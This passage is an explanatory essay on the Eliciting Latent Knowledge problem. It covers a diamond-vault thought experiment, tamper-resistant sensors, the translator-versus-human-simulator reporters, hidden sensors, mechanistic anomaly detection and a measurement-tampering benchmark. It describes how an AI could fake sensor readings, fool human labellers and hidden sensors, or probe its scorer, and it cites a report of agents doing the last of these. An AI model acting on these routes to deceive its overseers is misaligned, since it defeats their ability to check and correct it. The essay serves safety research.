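One respondent was fairly encouraging, writing that if safety came down to hardening sensors, tamper-proof hardware that destroys its secret when it detects trouble would be a relevant tool, and might plausibly hold up "even against wildly superhuman attackers". But the respondent doubted that the scenario would matter much in practice, and did not think anyone could rely on this approach in the worst case. The weak point was the tagging step, because although cryptography helps a great deal if the AI intercepts signals on their way into the data centre, the hardware, like a tamper-responding meter, must sense an attack before it can destroy the secret.

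A thief could also use a relay. If the camera takes 1,000 frames a second and accepts any answer that arrives by the next frame, the tag could answer from almost 150 kilometres away. Distance bounding would greatly reduce that distance, but it would still locate only the tag.

Earlier, a forum user called shemetz had proposed a similar scheme for the same vault, in which a chip on the diamond constantly sends a signed, timestamped signal. Another user answered that a thief could leave the chip behind by detaching it or by slicing off the piece of diamond it is attached to. shemetz then suggested covering every side with chips, making them fragile enough to break under a diamond cutter, or adding chips that confirm the weight on the pedestal and that nothing has come within 10 centimetres.

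A third user objected that to assume a tamper-proof chip is to assume the conclusion. The task was to get a true report about the diamond even when people cannot tell whether tampering has occurred, for instance because the AI uses physics they don't understand. The objection is fair if the chip is meant to solve the puzzle that Christiano and colleagues posed. It matters less to someone who wants a better vault, since engineers can test how well a chip resists attack, although only against attacks they can think of.

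### The translator and the simulator

Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor. They suggest adding a second output, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens. They label each case with the right answer. One then hopes that the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases that people can't follow.

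But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
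| A robber tapes a photograph over the camera, and people notice | "No" | "No" |
| A robber leaves a fake that no person could detect | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and the reporters agree on both. If people label the third, they will say "yes", which is the simulator's answer. More careful labelling doesn't remove the problem, because a simulator can learn to imitate careful people too.

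Training favours the simulator if people mislabel some of the cases. If they get 50 of 10,000 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 9,950. Without mistakes, the two reporters tie, and nobody has shown which one training would find. If it finds the simulator, the search once again rewards any plan that would fool a person.

One reason to hope for the translator is that the predictor has already worked out most of what the translator needs. But the predictor may describe the world quite differently from people. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that records what is at each point in space, while a person would think of the diamond only as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Converting between these descriptions is easy, but it could be much harder if the predictor reasons in terms nobody has thought of. Simulating a person might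 then be simpler to learn than translating. They call this problem ontology identification and treat it as a crucial part of the larger problem.

Even a perfect translator could not fully replace sensors. Training it requires access to the AI's internal calculations, which people have for their own AI but not for one that a rival state keeps to itself. The translator can also report only what the AI has worked out. If a technician lays the bypass cable without the AI's help, the AI may have no better evidence of it than the meter provides.

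### Sensors kept out of the training

Another proposal is to hide some sensors from the AI. The owners might install a second camera on a closed circuit and never train the AI on its pictures. If the AI then chose a plan to fool the first camera, the result would probably look wrong on the second.

According to *some hacky elk ideas*, a forum post, this works best when the hidden sensors record a whole type of data that the AI has ignored, and when faking that data takes separate work from faking the rest. For the server hall, a hidden heat sensor would be better than a second current transformer on the same cable. The post also attributes the difficulty to people lacking the predictor's information about which signs of tampering to look for.

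The worry is that the AI could discover the hidden sensors, either by noticing them directly or by inferring them from what the owners have bought and done. It doesn't have to be certain they exist, because a human simulator can predict what a suspected sensor would show and include that in its guess about what people will believe.

The hidden camera also becomes less reliable if the owners use it to choose which AI to keep. Suppose they check it after each round of training and start again whenever it reveals a theft. If every version of the AI tampers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the hidden camera as well, the chance that at least one of 20 versions fools it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The owners would then keep that version.

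Some people have suggested training a model to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of it, so that the owners could consult thousands of imaginary sensors. But the model may distinguish imaginary sensors from real ones, and nobody knows what it would then output for the imaginary ones. The tampering may also be so thorough that even a real sensor would show nothing wrong. In an extreme case, tiny machines could replace everything in the room and imitate the result of any experiment.

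Running experiments after the event has a similar weakness. The owners could ask a second AI for the shortest experiment that would show something wrong. Suppose a deception that takes 10N + 100 steps to set up takes N steps to expose, so a 2,100-step deception needs a 200-step experiment. But the second AI could produce equally alarming results in an untouched vault by tampering with it from scratch, which might take only 110 steps. The owners therefore couldn't tell from a short, alarming experiment whether the vault had already been tampered with.

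These examples show what could go wrong, but not that hidden sensors usually fail. David Johnston, a forum commenter (not the Johnston who tested seals), suggested that using hidden sensors and protecting people's judgement together might be easier than solving the elicitation problem in general, though he said he had not thought about it much. He may well be right about an AI that is only somewhat better than its overseers at planning.

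### Whether the picture has its usual cause

The human simulator is a problem because people can't label the hard cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need those labels. The method is to take cases where the owners are sure the diamond was safe, look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict a diamond on camera, and then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case.

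In the vault, the usual explanation for the picture might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement changed. It fails even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but the swap was a huge disturbance engineered to leave no difference.

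Let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe in situation x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new situation x*, one tries to calculate how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that explain the variation in the trusted cases. A large remainder makes the case suspicious. This method looks for unusual processing inside the model, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual situations.

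Mark Xu said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the aim is some guarantee that a system uses the same kind of reasoning in new situations as it did in training. His example was an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. In training the answer is always no, so its behaviour looks fine, but the checking might show up inside the model when the answer becomes yes.

The centre proposed toy problems for testing such methods. One uses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a glider that passes a sensor at (25, 25) reaches a second sensor at (75, 75) after 200 steps. Two separate gliders with the right timing could produce the same readings. The task is to tell these cases apart by looking inside a model that predicts the readings.

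The method needs a definition of what counts as an explanation, a way to find explanations for what real models do, and a way to check whether a particular case fits one. None of these existed when the centre proposed it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names finding the explanations as the likely main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to think it should be feasible.

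Unusual causes are also not always bad. In a comment on Paul Christiano's forum version of the 2022 post, Vaniver pointed out that people will often want an AI to do something new. If no drug has cured a particular cancer before, a new drug can't cure it for the normal reason. Vaniver allowed that the method might still work on a simpler question, such as whether the patient is healthy, because there are plenty of ordinary healthy people to learn from. Similarly, a more efficient chip would be an unusual reason for the server hall to draw less power, and the operator would be entitled to use it.

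### When the AI itself cannot tell

The centre has also considered a more basic obstacle. A model might predict the same result from two different causes, with no practical way to tell which one was at work. Its example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. The test checks this for a few values of a. It is nearly always right, but some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

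The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. A program that runs only this test calculates nothing that distinguishes 561 from 563, which is prime. An AI that used the test to search for a prime with some rare property might return a Carmichael number instead. If sensor tampering worked like this, an AI could choose plans that fool the camera without any part of it representing how they differ from plans that don't, so even a perfect translator would find no such distinction to report.

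This seems unlikely for a robbery. To predict a convincing fake picture in detail, a model would normally have to represent the fake, whereas whether a number is prime is closer to a fact with little structure. Some commenters took this view, and the centre agreed that such a model would be bizarre but wanted a way to rule it out. Mathematicians have tests that tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so the difficulty in this example is finding the better test automatically.

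### A benchmark for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the vault thought experiment into something researchers could measure. It introduced four text datasets in which each example comes with several measurements that usually, but not always, match the outcome people care about.

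| Dataset | Measurements | Outcome of interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks at the end of a short program | Whether the "Diamond" object is still in the program's vault | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's guess at what an auditor would find in three inquiries | Whether the AI in the story really made its profit target | The best technique improved on the baselines but was far from perfect |
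| Text properties | Three questions about an edited text | Whether one particular condition triggered the edits | The best technique clearly beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Test results for a piece of code | Whether the code is correct | No technique improved much on the baselines |

The ceiling here is the score of a model that Roger and colleagues trained on the true outcomes.

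In the diamond set, a "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code. The program then checks the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock in the vault passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because all the measurements are good even though the diamond is gone.

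The detector gets a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set that contains some unlabelled fake positives. For the diamond, the trusted set had 5,000 examples and the untrusted set had 20,000, of which 10 per cent were fake positives. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

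One of the more successful techniques looks for evidence of tampering. When the measurements disagree with each other, somebody has probably tampered with only some of them. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell such cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also detect tampering that had succeeded completely. It did best on the stories and also worked on the text properties. The classifier needs examples of incomplete tampering to learn from, and a prover that never left its tampering incomplete would not provide any.

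Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently. In their main discussion, none of the techniques comes close to the ceiling, but in their summary of the datasets, four do. We can safely conclude only that the techniques helped. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

A more lasting limitation is that Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed examples, so nothing was searching for ways past the detector. Suppose a detector passes every honest plan and only 1 per cent of tampering plans. If the vault's AI finds 10,000 tampering plans and 50 honest ones that all look good, the detector passes 100 tampering plans and all 50 honest ones, so two-thirds of the plans that pass still lose the diamond.

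### Work from 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center has kept working on explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026 or earlier) describes an algorithm that uses a simple neural network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, more efficiently than by running the network on many samples. This is progress towards understanding a network from its weights, but it is still a long way from telling whether a large model predicts a real diamond or a fake.

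*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) studies a simpler kind of tampering, consistently replacing one word with another while a language model writes. It measures how the model's confidence changes and has a jury of other language models judge whether the model noticed the wrong word. The benchmark covers 19 models whose weights are public. This setting is easier than the vault in one respect, because the model can compare each word that appears with its own prediction, while a model reading a power meter may have nothing comparable.

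An AI might also study parts of a check other than the sensors. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had broken out of a test seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their scorer worked.
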